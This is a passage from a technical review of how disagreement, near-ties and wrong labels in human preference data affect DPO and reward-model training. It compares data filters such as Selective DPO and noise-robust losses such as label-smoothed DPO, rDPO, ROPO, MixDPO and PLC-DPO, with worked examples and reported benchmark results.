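A share of 0.5 still doesn't show whether people see no difference or want opposite things, so it is better to record each annotator's answer, including ties and strength of preference. Collecting several labels for every pair would be expensive, but a reward model that predicts a distribution, like Zhang and colleagues', can flag likely disputes among the pairs that don't have several labels.

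Training on vote shares also does not make a policy divide its answers in the same proportion. If a share v of people prefer response A, the ideal DPO policy multiplies the reference model's odds of writing A rather than B by

(v / (1 − v))^(1/β).

With 70% support and β at 0.1, that factor is about 4,800. If the reference model is equally likely to write either response, the trained policy will almost never write the one that 30% of people prefer. With 55% support, the factor is still about 7. Even when the votes are recorded perfectly, someone has to decide what the policy should do for the minority.

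Some pairs should not be decided by vote. One annotator who notices an invented quotation should outweigh four who miss it, so the next step is to check the quotation or ask an expert. Safety rules can also override the majority. Zhang and colleagues mention developers who want a model to refuse if any user thinks it should, or to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. Annotators can apply such a standard consistently, and users get more predictable behavior.

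The case against a single standard is that it hides a value judgment in the labeling instructions. For the necklace question, a rule favoring short answers would only impose one group's taste on everyone. A single standard is easier to defend for factual accuracy and safety than for length, format or tone.

Even a developer with a fixed standard may need the minority votes. If 10% of people consider a response unsafe, a group of three annotators has only a 27% chance of including at least one of them, and a group of ten has a 65% chance. Keeping only the majority label would discard the objection even when someone raised it.

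## Discarding pairs after they are labelled

Most preference data sets contain only one label per pair. A developer who cannot pay for a second label can still look for pairs whose labels seem unreliable and train without them. However, this filtering can also remove the pairs that would have been most useful for training the policy.

Most filters use one of these tests:

- A score-gap filter drops a pair unless an outside reward model scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one by at least a set amount.
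- A loss filter trains a model on other pairs and drops the pair if that model finds its label improbable.
- A combined filter checks the label against both an outside reward model and an implicit margin.

The next table applies the first two tests to four made-up pairs. Score gaps and implicit margins are positive when they favor the chosen response. For simplicity, the model used for the loss filter has the same implicit margins as the policy being trained.

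| Pair | Score gap | Implicit margin | DPO loss | DPO weight | Score-gap filter | Loss filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, already learned | 4 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Keeps | Keeps |
| Clear, not yet learned | 4 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | Keeps | Borderline |
| Near-tie | 0.2 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | Drops | Borderline |
| Label contradicts the policy | 4 | −3 | 3.05 | 0.95 | Keeps | Drops |

The label that contradicts the policy gets about 20 times as much weight as the label the policy has already learned, and the near-tie gets about ten times as much. The size of the update also depends on how much the gradients of the two responses differ, so nearly identical responses move the policy little at any weight. The score-gap filter removes the near-tie but keeps the label that contradicts the policy. The loss filter removes that label but cannot separate the near-tie from the clear pair that the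 policy has yet to learn. If the outside reward model also supplied the labels, its score gap is never negative, so a score-gap filter cannot catch its confident mistakes.

### Selective DPO

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, built a loss filter called Selective DPO. It works as follows:

1. Split the data at random into two halves and train a model on each half by DPO.
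2. Use each model to compute the loss on the half it did not see.
3. Repeat with two more random splits. This makes six models in all and gives every pair three losses.
4. Rank the pairs by average loss, keep the easiest ones and train the policy on them, from easy to hard.

Gao and colleagues kept the easiest half of the pairs in UltraFeedback and reported win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark 9 to 16 points higher than with ordinary DPO. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the win rate rose from 12.5% to 28.9%. With the benchmark's correction for length, it rose from 15.1% to 27.1%, so some of the gain comes from longer answers, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge their method tends to favor.

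Training order mattered little. Policies trained on the easy pairs in random order did about as well, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones.

A pair's difficulty was also stable across models and training samples. Gao and colleagues trained four models ten times each on different samples of the data, and counted a test pair as learned once its implicit margin stayed above 0.4. The 300 test pairs were learned in much the same order in all 40 runs, and a pair's average held-out loss predicted its place in that order with a correlation of about 0.93.

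Ranking pairs by loss, from lowest to highest, is the same as ranking them by implicit margin, from most positive to most negative. Suppose the six models predict 70% of the labels correctly. Keeping the easiest half of the pairs then removes the 30% that the models got wrong, plus the 20% that they got right by the smallest margins, so the filter also discards near-ties. A developer who wanted to remove only the labels that the models contradict could drop at most 30% of the data.

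### Wrong labels or hard pairs

Gao and colleagues argue that most of the hard pairs are hard because they involve distinctions that exceed the capacity of the model in training, not because they are mistakes. They offer several tests in support.

In the first, they flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a small, high-quality data set, and performance still declined when training reached those pairs. But performance would decline even if wrong labels were the only problem with those pairs. Suppose one label in six is wrong and every wrong label is among the hardest 40%. Then 42% of the labels in that group are wrong, and flipping every label in the group leaves 58% wrong. Flipping cannot help with near-ties either, since neither label is better than the other.

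Flipping only the labels that a strong reward model disagrees with is a more careful correction, so it gives better evidence about the noise explanation. When Gao and colleagues did this, the length-corrected win rate rose by just 0.3 points on the Mistral model and 0.9 on a Llama model. Label smoothing, which here assumed that each label had a 60% chance of being right, did no better. These results count against the noise explanation, but only to the extent that the reward model can recognize a wrong label.

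They also found that the best share of the data to keep rose with model size, from 64% for a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion, based on curves fitted to ten runs per size. The capacity explanation predicts this trend, because a larger model can learn finer distinctions, but label noise could also produce it. If one label in six is wrong, a perfect ranking would put all the mislabelled pairs last, and the best cut would keep the top 83%. A small model ranks less accurately, so a filter based on it has to drop many correctly labelled pairs to remove the mislabelled ones.

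Two other findings suggest that noise plays a part. Hard pairs did more damage in UltraFeedback, which has known labeling errors, than in the cleaner data set. Deng and colleagues also found that a model trained only on pairs with strongly negative margins reduced its training loss as fast as one trained only on pairs with strongly positive margins. A model should be slow to learn pairs beyond its capacity. But when trained only on contradicted labels, it may learn them easily by adopting the opposite preference, even if it has trouble learning them together with the rest of the data.

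Selective DPO can help whether the discarded pairs are mislabelled or correctly labelled but too hard for the model. A developer should correct the wrong labels, but the correctly labelled pairs are worth keeping for a larger model. Asking experts to check a sample of the discarded pairs would show which kind is more common.

### Near-ties and contradicted labels

Deng and colleagues compared the harm from near-ties with the harm from contradicted labels. They used DPO to train a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs at a time. They chose the pairs by score gap or implicit margin from three data sets (Reddit summaries, helpful and harmless dialogue, and UltraFeedback). GPT-4 judged the results. The table shows win rates in percent.

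| Pairs used for training | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Most positive score gap | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Score gap near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Most negative score gap | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Most positive implicit margin | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margin near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative implicit margin | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
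| Both measures combined | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| The whole data set | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Compared with training on random pairs, training on near-ties lowered win rates by 3 to 10 points, and training on pairs whose labels a model firmly contradicted lowered them by about 15 to 57 points. A developer with time for only one filter would therefore do better to discard the pairs with contradicted labels.

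Neither measure was reliable alone. On summaries, pairs with the most positive implicit margins did worse than random pairs. On dialogue, pairs with the largest score gaps did slightly worse than random pairs, even though the reward model that produced the scores was one of the leading models of its size.

To combine the measures, Deng and colleagues rescale each one to a number between 0 and 1, which they treat as the probability that the label is right. They then compute

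P = p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)].

If both measures give 0.7, P is 0.84. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.3, P is 0.79, so moderate support from both raises P more than strong support from one and opposition from the other. The formula assumes that the two measures err independently. If both favor long responses, P will be too high whenever the annotator chose the longer one.

In a larger test on AlpacaEval 2, they kept about 6,000 pairs, a tenth of the data. Policies trained on these pairs had win rates about 4 points higher than policies trained on all the data, for two Llama 3 models and two versions of UltraFeedback. When win rates were corrected for length, the combined measure beat the better single measure by only 0.2 to 1.3 points in each case. Its main advantage is that it did well in all of them, whereas the better single measure varied by data set.

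Deng and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer large margins. Label noise makes a model underestimate reward differences. Suppose the true difference is 2, so that 88% of labels should favor the better response, but 20% of labels flip at random. Only 73% then favor it, and the estimated difference falls to about 1. Selecting pairs with strong support for their labels raises the estimate, but can raise it too far. If all the remaining labels agree with a single reward function, the loss keeps falling as the rewards grow, so training needs regularization or early stopping.

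A filter can also make annotators appear to agree when they don't. If 30% of annotators honestly prefer the less popular kind of answer, dropping every label that differs from a model's prediction may remove their preference from the data set entirely.

### Pairs that the policy has not yet learned

Filters that favor large margins keep many pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. These pairs do little harm because their DPO weight is small, but the policy also learns little from them. Selecting pairs by the alignment potential that Huang and colleagues propose removes them. This is the size of the score gap minus the size of the implicit margin. The four pairs in the first table score 1, 4, 0.2 and 1, so the clear pair that the policy has not yet learned scores far higher than the others.

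The measure is designed to ignore the signs of the two numbers. If the signs were kept, the contradicted pair in the table would score 7 and rank first. In Huang and colleagues' real example of a wrong answer that the reward model preferred, the signed version gives 11.7, nearly seven times the average. They also asked GPT-4 to judge the top tenth of pairs under each version, and its judgments matched the reward model's labels much more often when the ranking ignored the signs. But ignoring the signs also gives a low score to pairs where the policy is confidently wrong and the reward model is right, so training does little to correct those errors.

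Huang and colleagues kept the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000, and trained a Llama and a Gemma model on them. These models beat those trained on a random 40% by 2.5 and 6.2 points on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts. Selecting pairs by alignment potential also worked better than selecting them by score gaps or small implicit margins alone. They mostly used SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. They computed implicit margins from length-adjusted probabilities because DPO's own margins are all zero before training. Score gaps and implicit margins have different scales, so a developer has to tune how much the implicit margin counts.

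Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, reached a related rule by estimating the influence of each pair. Influence here is how closely the training step for one pair matches the step that would most reduce the loss on a separate validation set. They divided 5,000 pairs into thirds and continued training on each third:

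- With the lowest influence, loss on new pairs rose, and the policy came to prefer the rejected responses.
- With the highest influence, loss on new pairs fell and then rose again, because the policy became very confident about some pairs and worse on many others.
- With medium influence, loss on new pairs fell steadily.

Computing influence took about ten hours for 5,000 pairs and a model with 1 billion parameters, so Zhang and colleagues approximate it with the implicit margin and with the drop in a pair's loss when a model trained on the validation set replaces the current one. Keeping the pairs in the middle range on both measures takes about five minutes. This removes pairs whose labels are strongly contradicted, as Selective DPO does, and also many pairs the policy has already learned.

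The researchers kept 64% of UltraFeedback to train a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. On the data set's own test prompts, the trained model beat the starting model 84% of the time, compared with 78% after training on all the data and 75% after training on a random 64%. Training on only the discarded pairs gave a win rate of 64%, so they were less useful on average than the kept pairs but still improved the model.

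The rule did better than alignment potential on Llama and about as well on a Qwen model. As in Lin and colleagues' experiments, the useful pairs differed between models, with more overlap within a model family than across families.

### When small implicit margins seem to help

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite of Selective DPO. They rank labeled pairs by implicit margin and keep the 10% with the smallest margins. On four data sets, policies trained on these pairs had length-corrected win rates about 1 point higher than policies trained on a random 10%. Their gains over policies trained on all the data ranged from none to 2.4 points. Reward models trained on the selected pairs also did better than those trained on random pairs, but on three of the four data sets they scored lower than reward models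 trained on all the data.

They argue that the DPO weight is largest when the margin is zero. This holds only among pairs with non-negative margins, because negative margins have even larger weights. Their procedure also ranks pairs by signed margin, so it picks the pairs whose labels conflict most with the scoring model's scores before it picks any near-ties. In Deng and colleagues' tests, these conflicting pairs were the worst to train on.

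The source of the margins probably explains part of the difference. Gao and Deng and their colleagues computed them with models trained on other pairs from the same data set. Such a model learns what that data set's labels usually reward, so a strongly negative margin suggests that the label breaks the pattern. Qi and colleagues used a Llama 3 model that had already been aligned elsewhere. A negative margin from that model may only mean that its training data rewarded something else, in which case the pair can teach the new policy something useful.

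Yang and colleagues' success with small-margin pairs is easier to reconcile with Selective DPO. They ranked pairs by the size of the margin before any labels existed, so they selected pairs with nearly even predictions and avoided pairs whose labels would contradict a confident prediction. Their labels also contained no human noise.

### Ambiguous labels in reward modeling

Nearly all of this evidence concerns DPO. For reward models, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports that ambiguous labels increase regret, the reward lost by following the trained model's choices instead of the best ones.

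Luo and colleagues ran a simulation with a known reward function, two possible responses to each prompt and about 16,000 comparisons for training. In 10 to 80% of the comparisons, they replaced the true preference probability with a random number between 40% and 60%. As this share grew, regret on clean test data rose and results varied more from run to run. They conclude that developers should curate preference data carefully and may need to filter out ambiguous samples.

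However, the simulation does not test filtering. Each ambiguous label replaced a clear one, so the reward model also had fewer clear labels to learn from. A test of filtering would compare training on the same clear labels with and without the ambiguous ones.

The altered pairs also differed from ordinary near-ties because their new probabilities had nothing to do with the true rewards. A pair with a large reward difference could therefore receive a coin-toss label, and training on that label leads the model to underestimate the difference. On a true near-tie, a coin-toss label is consistent with the rewards and can still be informative. The result is a reason to remove labels from careless annotators, but it provides little evidence on whether to discard near-ties that people judged carefully.

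Luo and colleagues also prove that regret shrinks faster when the best response to most prompts is clearly better than the alternatives. This condition applies to the responses the reward model will have to choose between, so deleting close pairs from the training data does not widen the gaps in quality between them.

### Filtering labels that a model made itself

A policy can also produce its own training data by writing several responses for a reward model to rank. Errors in the ranking enter the next round of training. *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) filters these labels with a method called UPO, which scores pairs with BALD's formula but favours low scores instead of high ones.

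UPO first pairs responses from the top of the ranking with responses from the bottom. A classifier built from the policy then predicts whether each pair is ranked correctly. It does this ten times, each time with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and the spread of the ten predictions gives an estimate of mutual information. BALD would send the pairs with the highest mutual information to an annotator, but UPO favors those with the lowest. The difference makes sense because UPO relies on the model's own labels, which cannot, unlike an annotator, supply knowledge that the model lacks.

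On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate was 13.0% with UPO, 10.8% without the uncertainty filter and 9.1% with ordinary DPO. Accuracy on a set of school math problems was 88.2% before any preference training, 87.1% after training without the filter and 88.9% with it, so unfiltered labels from the model's own loop made it slightly worse at math. Wang and colleagues also checked the labels on three test sets of 200 pairs each. Selecting pairs by uncertainty let through fewer wrong labels than selecting them at random or by the largest score gap.

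However, a label can have low mutual information and still be wrong. Mutual information is zero whenever the ten predictions agree, whether they all give the label a 95%, 50% or 5% chance of being right. Under the published formula, near-ties and labels that the classifier rates as very likely wrong are therefore as likely to pass as labels that it rates as very likely right.

The loop can also reinforce its own errors. Wang and colleagues argue that a classifier that compares two responses avoids this bias in the reward model. But the classifier starts as a copy of the policy and learns from the same original labels as the reward model, so the two can share mistakes. If both have learned to favor longer answers, the classifier will give high confidence to pairs in which the longer answer won. Those pairs pass the filter, and the next versions of all three models learn from them. In Wang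 and colleagues' test, the win rate against the starting model rose from 69.9% to 71.5% in the second round and fell to 70.2% in the third. This small drop doesn't prove that the models were reinforcing their errors, but a developer could check by having people label a random sample of the accepted pairs in each round.

### How wide a gap to require

As Melikidze and colleagues also found, a larger gap is not always better. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) had four models write 200 responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. They picked seven per prompt: the best, the worst, the one closest to the average score, and those one and two standard deviations above and below it. They made a separate DPO data set from each of the 21 possible pairings.

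Pairs with small gaps did poorly. For one Llama 3 model, pairing responses one and two standard deviations above average gave a length-corrected win rate of 34.6%, while pairing responses two standard deviations above and below average gave 48.2%. Pairing the best response with the worst gave a win rate about 3 points below 48.2%, even though it produced the lowest training loss. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the best–worst pairs caused overfitting.

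None of the 21 data sets made a policy worse than its starting model, so the small-gap pairs still helped a little. When the number of pairs is fixed, as it was here, using small-gap pairs means giving up better ones. But a developer who filters an existing data set has no replacements for the pairs the filter removes.

### What published recipes do

Meta's Llama 3 recipe is an early example from a large developer. As Liu and colleagues point out, Meta discarded pairs on which annotators had only a weak preference, so it relied on the annotators to identify near-ties. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta also trained mainly on the most recent batches of pairs, whose responses came from the best models of earlier rounds. It added a term to the DPO loss that rewards the policy for producing the chosen responses, to keep their probability from falling.

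Newer recipes, mostly from smaller research projects, tend to use a model's scores instead:

- *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) requires a minimum gap in safety scores and also drops a pair if the chosen response is itself unsafe. The second rule rejects the kind of pair that Geng and colleagues found useful, in which both responses are poor but one is better.
- *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) drops a pair if the rejected response scores at least as high as the chosen one. This removes contradicted labels and exact ties but keeps small positive gaps.
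- *DharmaOCR* (2026), which trains models to transcribe documents, asks for a gap of at least 200 points if the better response scores 900 or more, and at least 400 if it scores between 800 and 900. It sets no upper limit.
- *P²-DPO* (2026), which aims to reduce hallucination, measures how much more probable the chosen response is than the rejected one under the reference model. It keeps the central 95% of pairs and drops both extremes, so near-ties by this measure stay in.

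The *P²-DPO* filter removes fewer than 300 of 5,733 pairs, while Selective DPO removes half of UltraFeedback. Strict filters have risks. Pang and colleagues found that pairs with small score gaps slow DPO down, but they cite work in which removing difficult pairs made policies less truthful.

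## Keeping uncertain pairs under a different loss

A developer can also keep uncertain pairs and change how the policy learns from them. Near-ties have the least reliable labels, but only some losses designed for noisy labels reduce their influence. Others leave near-ties at full strength or strengthen them.

### Two losses for flipped labels

Eric Mitchell proposed label-smoothed DPO in a 2023 note. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) analyzed the method in *Provably Robust DPO* and introduced an alternative, rDPO. Both methods assume that labels flip at random with probability ε.

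Let m be the implicit margin in favor of the chosen response. The DPO loss is −log σ(m) if the label is right and −log σ(−m) if it should be reversed. Label-smoothed DPO adds the two in proportion to their probabilities:

(1 − ε)[−log σ(m)] + ε[−log σ(−m)].

rDPO subtracts the second term and rescales the result:

{(1 − ε)[−log σ(m)] − ε[−log σ(−m)]} / (1 − 2ε).

The pull of a label is the rate at which its loss falls as the margin grows. For plain DPO this is the familiar weight σ(−m). Because σ(m) and σ(−m) add up to 1, the other two pulls simplify to

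label-smoothed DPO: (1 − ε)σ(−m) − εσ(m) = σ(−m) − ε

rDPO: [(1 − ε)σ(−m) + εσ(m)] / (1 − 2ε) = σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε).

Smoothing subtracts a constant from every pull, and rDPO adds one. With an assumed flip rate of 20%, the constants are 0.20 and 0.33:

| Implicit margin | DPO | Label-smoothed DPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (already learned) | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| −3 (label contradicts the policy) | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 |

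Part of rDPO's increase comes from its division by 1 − 2ε, which Chowdhury and colleagues note does not change the best policy. Without it, the pull at a zero margin is 0.5 for any flip rate, as in plain DPO, and the other two pulls in the rDPO column become 0.23 and 0.77. With or without the division, rDPO does not weaken the pull on near-ties.

The two losses correct different problems. Suppose 90% of people prefer response A, but 20% of the labels flip, so only 74% of the labels favor A. The next table shows the preference probability that minimizes each loss given many such labels.

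| True preference for A | DPO | Label-smoothed DPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 64% | 90% |
| 55% | 53% | 52% | 55% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Plain DPO learns how often the observed labels favor the preferred response, which understates the true preference. Label smoothing moves the prediction further from the true preference, and rDPO recovers it.

Smoothing is useful when a pair has only one label and the policy could memorize it. The plain DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, however weak the real preference is. The smoothed loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39, where the policy gives the label an 80% chance, so training reduces any larger margin.

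rDPO has no such brake. Its pull never drops below 0.33 at this flip rate, so its loss can fall without limit, and the theory behind it has to assume that the policy's parameters are bounded. On an exact tie with one label, rDPO pushes the policy hard in a random direction. These pushes cancel out only across many similar ties. Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds show the cost in data: at a flip rate of 20%, rDPO needs roughly 2.8 times as many labels as DPO needs with clean ones, and at 40% it needs 25 times as many.

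### One flip rate for every pair

Both losses apply a single flip rate to the whole data set. Suppose labels flip 5% of the time on clear pairs and 35% of the time on close ones, and the data set has equal numbers of each. The average flip rate is 20%, but that figure is wrong for every pair:

- On a clear pair with a true preference of 90%, 86% of labels favor A. Correcting for 20% flips gives (0.86 − 0.20)/0.60 = 110%. No finite margin satisfies this, so rDPO keeps pushing the margin up.
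- On a close pair with a true preference of 60%, 53% of labels favor A. The same correction gives 55%, so rDPO still understates the preference.

The loss therefore overcorrects the clean labels and undercorrects the noisy ones.

Honest disagreement between annotators can also lead rDPO to the wrong preference. If no labels are flipped but 17% of those on every pair favor the less popular response, the correct preference is 83%. A developer who enters 17% as the flip rate ε makes rDPO treat all the minority labels as mistakes and correct the preference to 100%. Agreement between annotators is therefore a poor guide to ε.

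rDPO did very well in a test that matched its assumptions. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 with rDPO, 0.88 with DPO and 0.83 with label-smoothed DPO. DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. But before adding the flips, the researchers had removed every pair with a reward difference of 0.1 or less, so the test says little about near-ties.

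They also used Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, whose real flip rate is unknown. Compared with its starting point, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters improved its win rate by 51% with rDPO, 46% with DPO and 39% with label-smoothed DPO. They tried four flip rates for rDPO, found that 10% worked best, and then used 10% for label smoothing too, which gives rDPO an advantage in the comparison.

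Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training library, also gives 10% as the typical flip rate. In another version of the *TRL documentation*, one setting, label_smoothing, controls both losses, so a developer who switches between them can reverse the effect on near-ties without changing the setting. *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* (Huang, Sharma and Mao, 2024) proposes basing the smoothing on confidence, which is one way to let the correction vary between pairs.

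### Weakening contradicted labels

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, take aim at high-loss pairs instead of near-ties. Their pull is

[4α/(1 + α)²] σ(−m)[1 + ασ(m)],

where α is at least 1 and sets how strongly the method suppresses contradicted labels. With α = 10, the pull is 0.17 at a margin of 3, 0.99 at a margin of 0 and 0.46 at a margin of −3. A near-tie gets almost the largest possible pull, which is 1. Liang and colleagues describe the loss as suppressing pairs with "high uncertainty", but by this they mean pairs whose label the policy contradicts.

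ROPO alternates between training with this loss and dropping a fixed share of pairs with the highest losses. It also generates new responses to make up for the information lost with the discarded prompts. On three data sets, its win rate fell by at most 4% when the researchers flipped 40% of the labels.

Near-ties make the filtering step harder. Liang and colleagues calculate how close a DPO policy must be to its final predictions before a correctly labeled pair is sure to have a lower loss than a mislabeled one. If 30% of labels flip and the true preference is 60% on both pairs, the policy's predictions must be within 4 percentage points of its final ones. A policy is unlikely to be that close midway through training.

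### Why both responses can lose probability

Changing the weight of a pair cannot prevent likelihood displacement, the fall in the probability of both responses. To see why, let a be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and b the gradient of the rejected one's. A DPO step moves the policy's parameters along a − b. For a small step, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

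chosen: a·a − a·b

rejected: a·b − b·b.

The chosen response loses probability when a·b is larger than a·a. This happens if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is longer.

| Cosine between the gradients | Chosen response | Rejected response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.70 | −1.95 | 2.65 |
| 0.9 | −0.35 | −0.90 | 0.55 |

In this example, a has length 1 and b has length 1.5. The difference between the responses grows in both rows, so the loss falls in both. But in the second row, the policy becomes less likely to write the response that people preferred.

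Responses that share most of their words tend to have similar gradients, which puts nearly identical responses at risk. Two very different responses of equal merit are at much less risk, even though both pairs may have a score gap of zero. A positive weight multiplies both changes equally, so it affects their size but not their direction.

*C-3DPO* (2025) examines several algorithms related to DPO in which the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses also fall or even collapse to zero. According to Hugging Face, DPO usually widens the margin between the two by making rejected responses less likely, not by making chosen ones more likely.

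Imitation avoids the conflict because it moves the parameters only along a. The chosen response's log-probability then changes in proportion to a·a, which cannot be negative.

### Imitating the preferred response

Pang and colleagues use imitation for pairs with small score gaps. To check that such pairs were a problem for DPO, they first divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the scores a language model had given the two responses. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 5,000 pairs from each group. The smaller the gaps, the worse the model did on AlpacaEval 2 and the more slowly its training loss fell.

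Their method, MixDPO, has two stages. The policy first learns by DPO from the pairs with larger gaps, in order from the largest to the smallest. It then learns to imitate the chosen responses in the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5, ignoring the rejected ones. GPT-4.1 judged the results:

| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
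| Starting model | 3.7% | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% |

MixDPO clearly did best on AlpacaEval 2 but scored almost 4 points lower than DPO on the harder prompts of Arena-Hard. With a Mistral model, the length-corrected win rate rose from 5.1% to 7.7%, and the Arena-Hard result hardly changed.

Pang and colleagues conclude that close pairs contain useful supervision if the policy learns from them in the right way. But imitation uses only one response from each pair, so the benefit might come from the extra training text rather than the preference.

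The likely number of exact ties supports this explanation. For another experiment, the researchers took 4,000 pairs from UltraFeedback in which both responses had the same score. These would all fall below the 0.5 threshold, so more than half of the 7,387 pairs were probably exact ties. The scores give no reason to choose one response in a tied pair over the other, and the policy would presumably have learned as much from either.

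Extra text does not always help, however. Imitating the chosen responses in the whole data set, with no DPO, lowered the Llama model's length-corrected win rate to 0.3%, far below its starting point. Raising the threshold to 1, so that the policy imitated 18,653 responses, lowered MixDPO's win rate from 14.4% to 6.5%. Imitation after DPO therefore seems to work better when the stage is short.

Imitation training on close pairs may help by shortening the answers. Pang and colleagues compared three ways of treating these pairs after the same DPO stage: more DPO, no further training, and imitation. Compared with no further training, imitation notably raised the length-corrected win rate but did not change the uncorrected one much. They say the imitation stage counteracts DPO's tendency to produce overly long responses.

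They also swapped the closest tenth of pairs with the next closest tenth, so that the policy imitated responses from pairs with slightly larger gaps. The length-corrected win rate fell to 8.7%. The drop could mean that the closest pairs are especially useful for imitation, or it could have come from sending those pairs back to DPO. A cleaner test would keep the DPO stage fixed and have the policy imitate the rejected responses in the same 7,387 pairs. If the gain remained, it would not have depended on the preference labels.

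MixDPO also depends heavily on how a developer measures closeness. The length-corrected win rate was 7.1% when a reward model's score gap replaced the original ratings, and 8.8% when the distance between the responses' embeddings replaced them. Both are below plain DPO's 9.4%, although these runs also used a lower learning rate.

### Clean, flipped or tied

PLC-DPO, Cho and colleagues' method, reinforces each pair's label, reverses it or treats the pair as a tie, based on the policy's own implicit margin.

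Margins grow during training, so the method first compares each one with a running average:

z = (m − average margin) / standard deviation of the margins.

It then computes three scores, where the constants c control the starting weights and the temperatures τ control how fast the weights change:

clean: c₁ + z/τ₁

flipped: c₂ − z/τ₁

tie: c₃ − |z|/τ₂.

Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum gives three weights that add up to 1. Each weight multiplies its own loss:

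- The clean loss is the DPO loss, −log σ(m), which increases the margin.
- The flipped loss is −log σ(−m), which increases the margin in the opposite direction.
- The tie loss is log(1 + exp(|m|)), which is lowest at a margin of zero and pulls the margin towards it from either side.

Early in training, the margins say little about the labels. PLC-DPO therefore uses plain DPO during a warm-up period, which lasts for 7% of training by default, and introduces the correction gradually. A confidence gate also limits the correction for each pair. Confidence is

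[(largest weight − 1/3) / (2/3)]^κ,

where κ sets how cautious the method is. If the weights are equal, confidence is zero and the pair gets plain DPO. Otherwise, the final loss is a mixture of plain DPO and the corrected loss. In one set of measurements, the corrected loss had an average share of about 29% over the whole run.

Cho and colleagues trained policies on four data sets and compared each with a DPO policy trained on the same data. A reward model judged the answers. There were 57 combinations of data set, model and benchmark, and a win rate of 50 means no difference from DPO:

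| Training data | PLC-DPO | rDPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 60.7 | 45.4 | 59.6 |
| HH-Golden | 74.3 | 78.9 | 39.0 |
| Nectar | 50.6 | 49.2 | 34.6 |
| ORPO-mix | 50.2 | 48.1 | 48.9 |
| All 57 combinations | 60.5 | 55.5 | 46.7 |

PLC-DPO had the highest average, 5 points above the next-best method. It barely improved on DPO on Nectar and ORPO-mix, whose labels Cho and colleagues describe as comparatively clean. ROPO nearly matched PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback but did much worse than DPO on two of the other data sets, so suppressing contradicted labels can hurt performance.

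The figures in the rDPO column may describe a different method with a similar name, because Cho and colleagues' list of baselines credits rDPO to a paper on separating length from quality, not to Chowdhury and colleagues. rDPO's second place also depends entirely on HH-Golden, since its win rate was below 50% on the other three data sets.

Most of PLC-DPO's benefit seems to come from flipping labels. On four benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 59.0 with the full method, 57.6 without the tie option and 51.6 without the flipped option. Removing the warm-up and the gate lowered the average to 48.9, worse than plain DPO. These are single runs, and in a separate test with three random seeds, scores on one benchmark varied by about 7 points. The 1.4-point drop from removing the tie option could therefore be chance.

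### Detecting ties from the policy's own margin

To check whether the tie weight responds to human ambiguity, Cho and colleagues applied a policy trained on UltraFeedback to MultiPref, the data set with several annotators per pair:

| Annotators' votes | Pairs | Average tie weight |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 4,413 | 0.081 |
| Divided | 4,774 | 0.090 |
| Mostly ties | 1,274 | 0.100 |

The weight on the tie option rises in the right order, and with thousands of pairs the differences are statistically clear, but they are tiny. Even when most annotators called a tie, the method gave that option only a tenth of the total weight on average. A developer could not use such small differences in averages to tell which individual pairs are ambiguous.

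Exact ties show the same weakness. The researchers mixed pairs with equal scores into UltraFeedback and looked at the weights each kind of pair received:

| Weight | Added ties | Other pairs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.711 | 0.789 | 0.659 |
| Flipped | 0.194 | 0.127 | 0.659 |
| Tie | 0.094 | 0.084 | 0.619 |

An AUROC of 0.5 would be chance, and the flipped weight identified ties better than the tie weight did.

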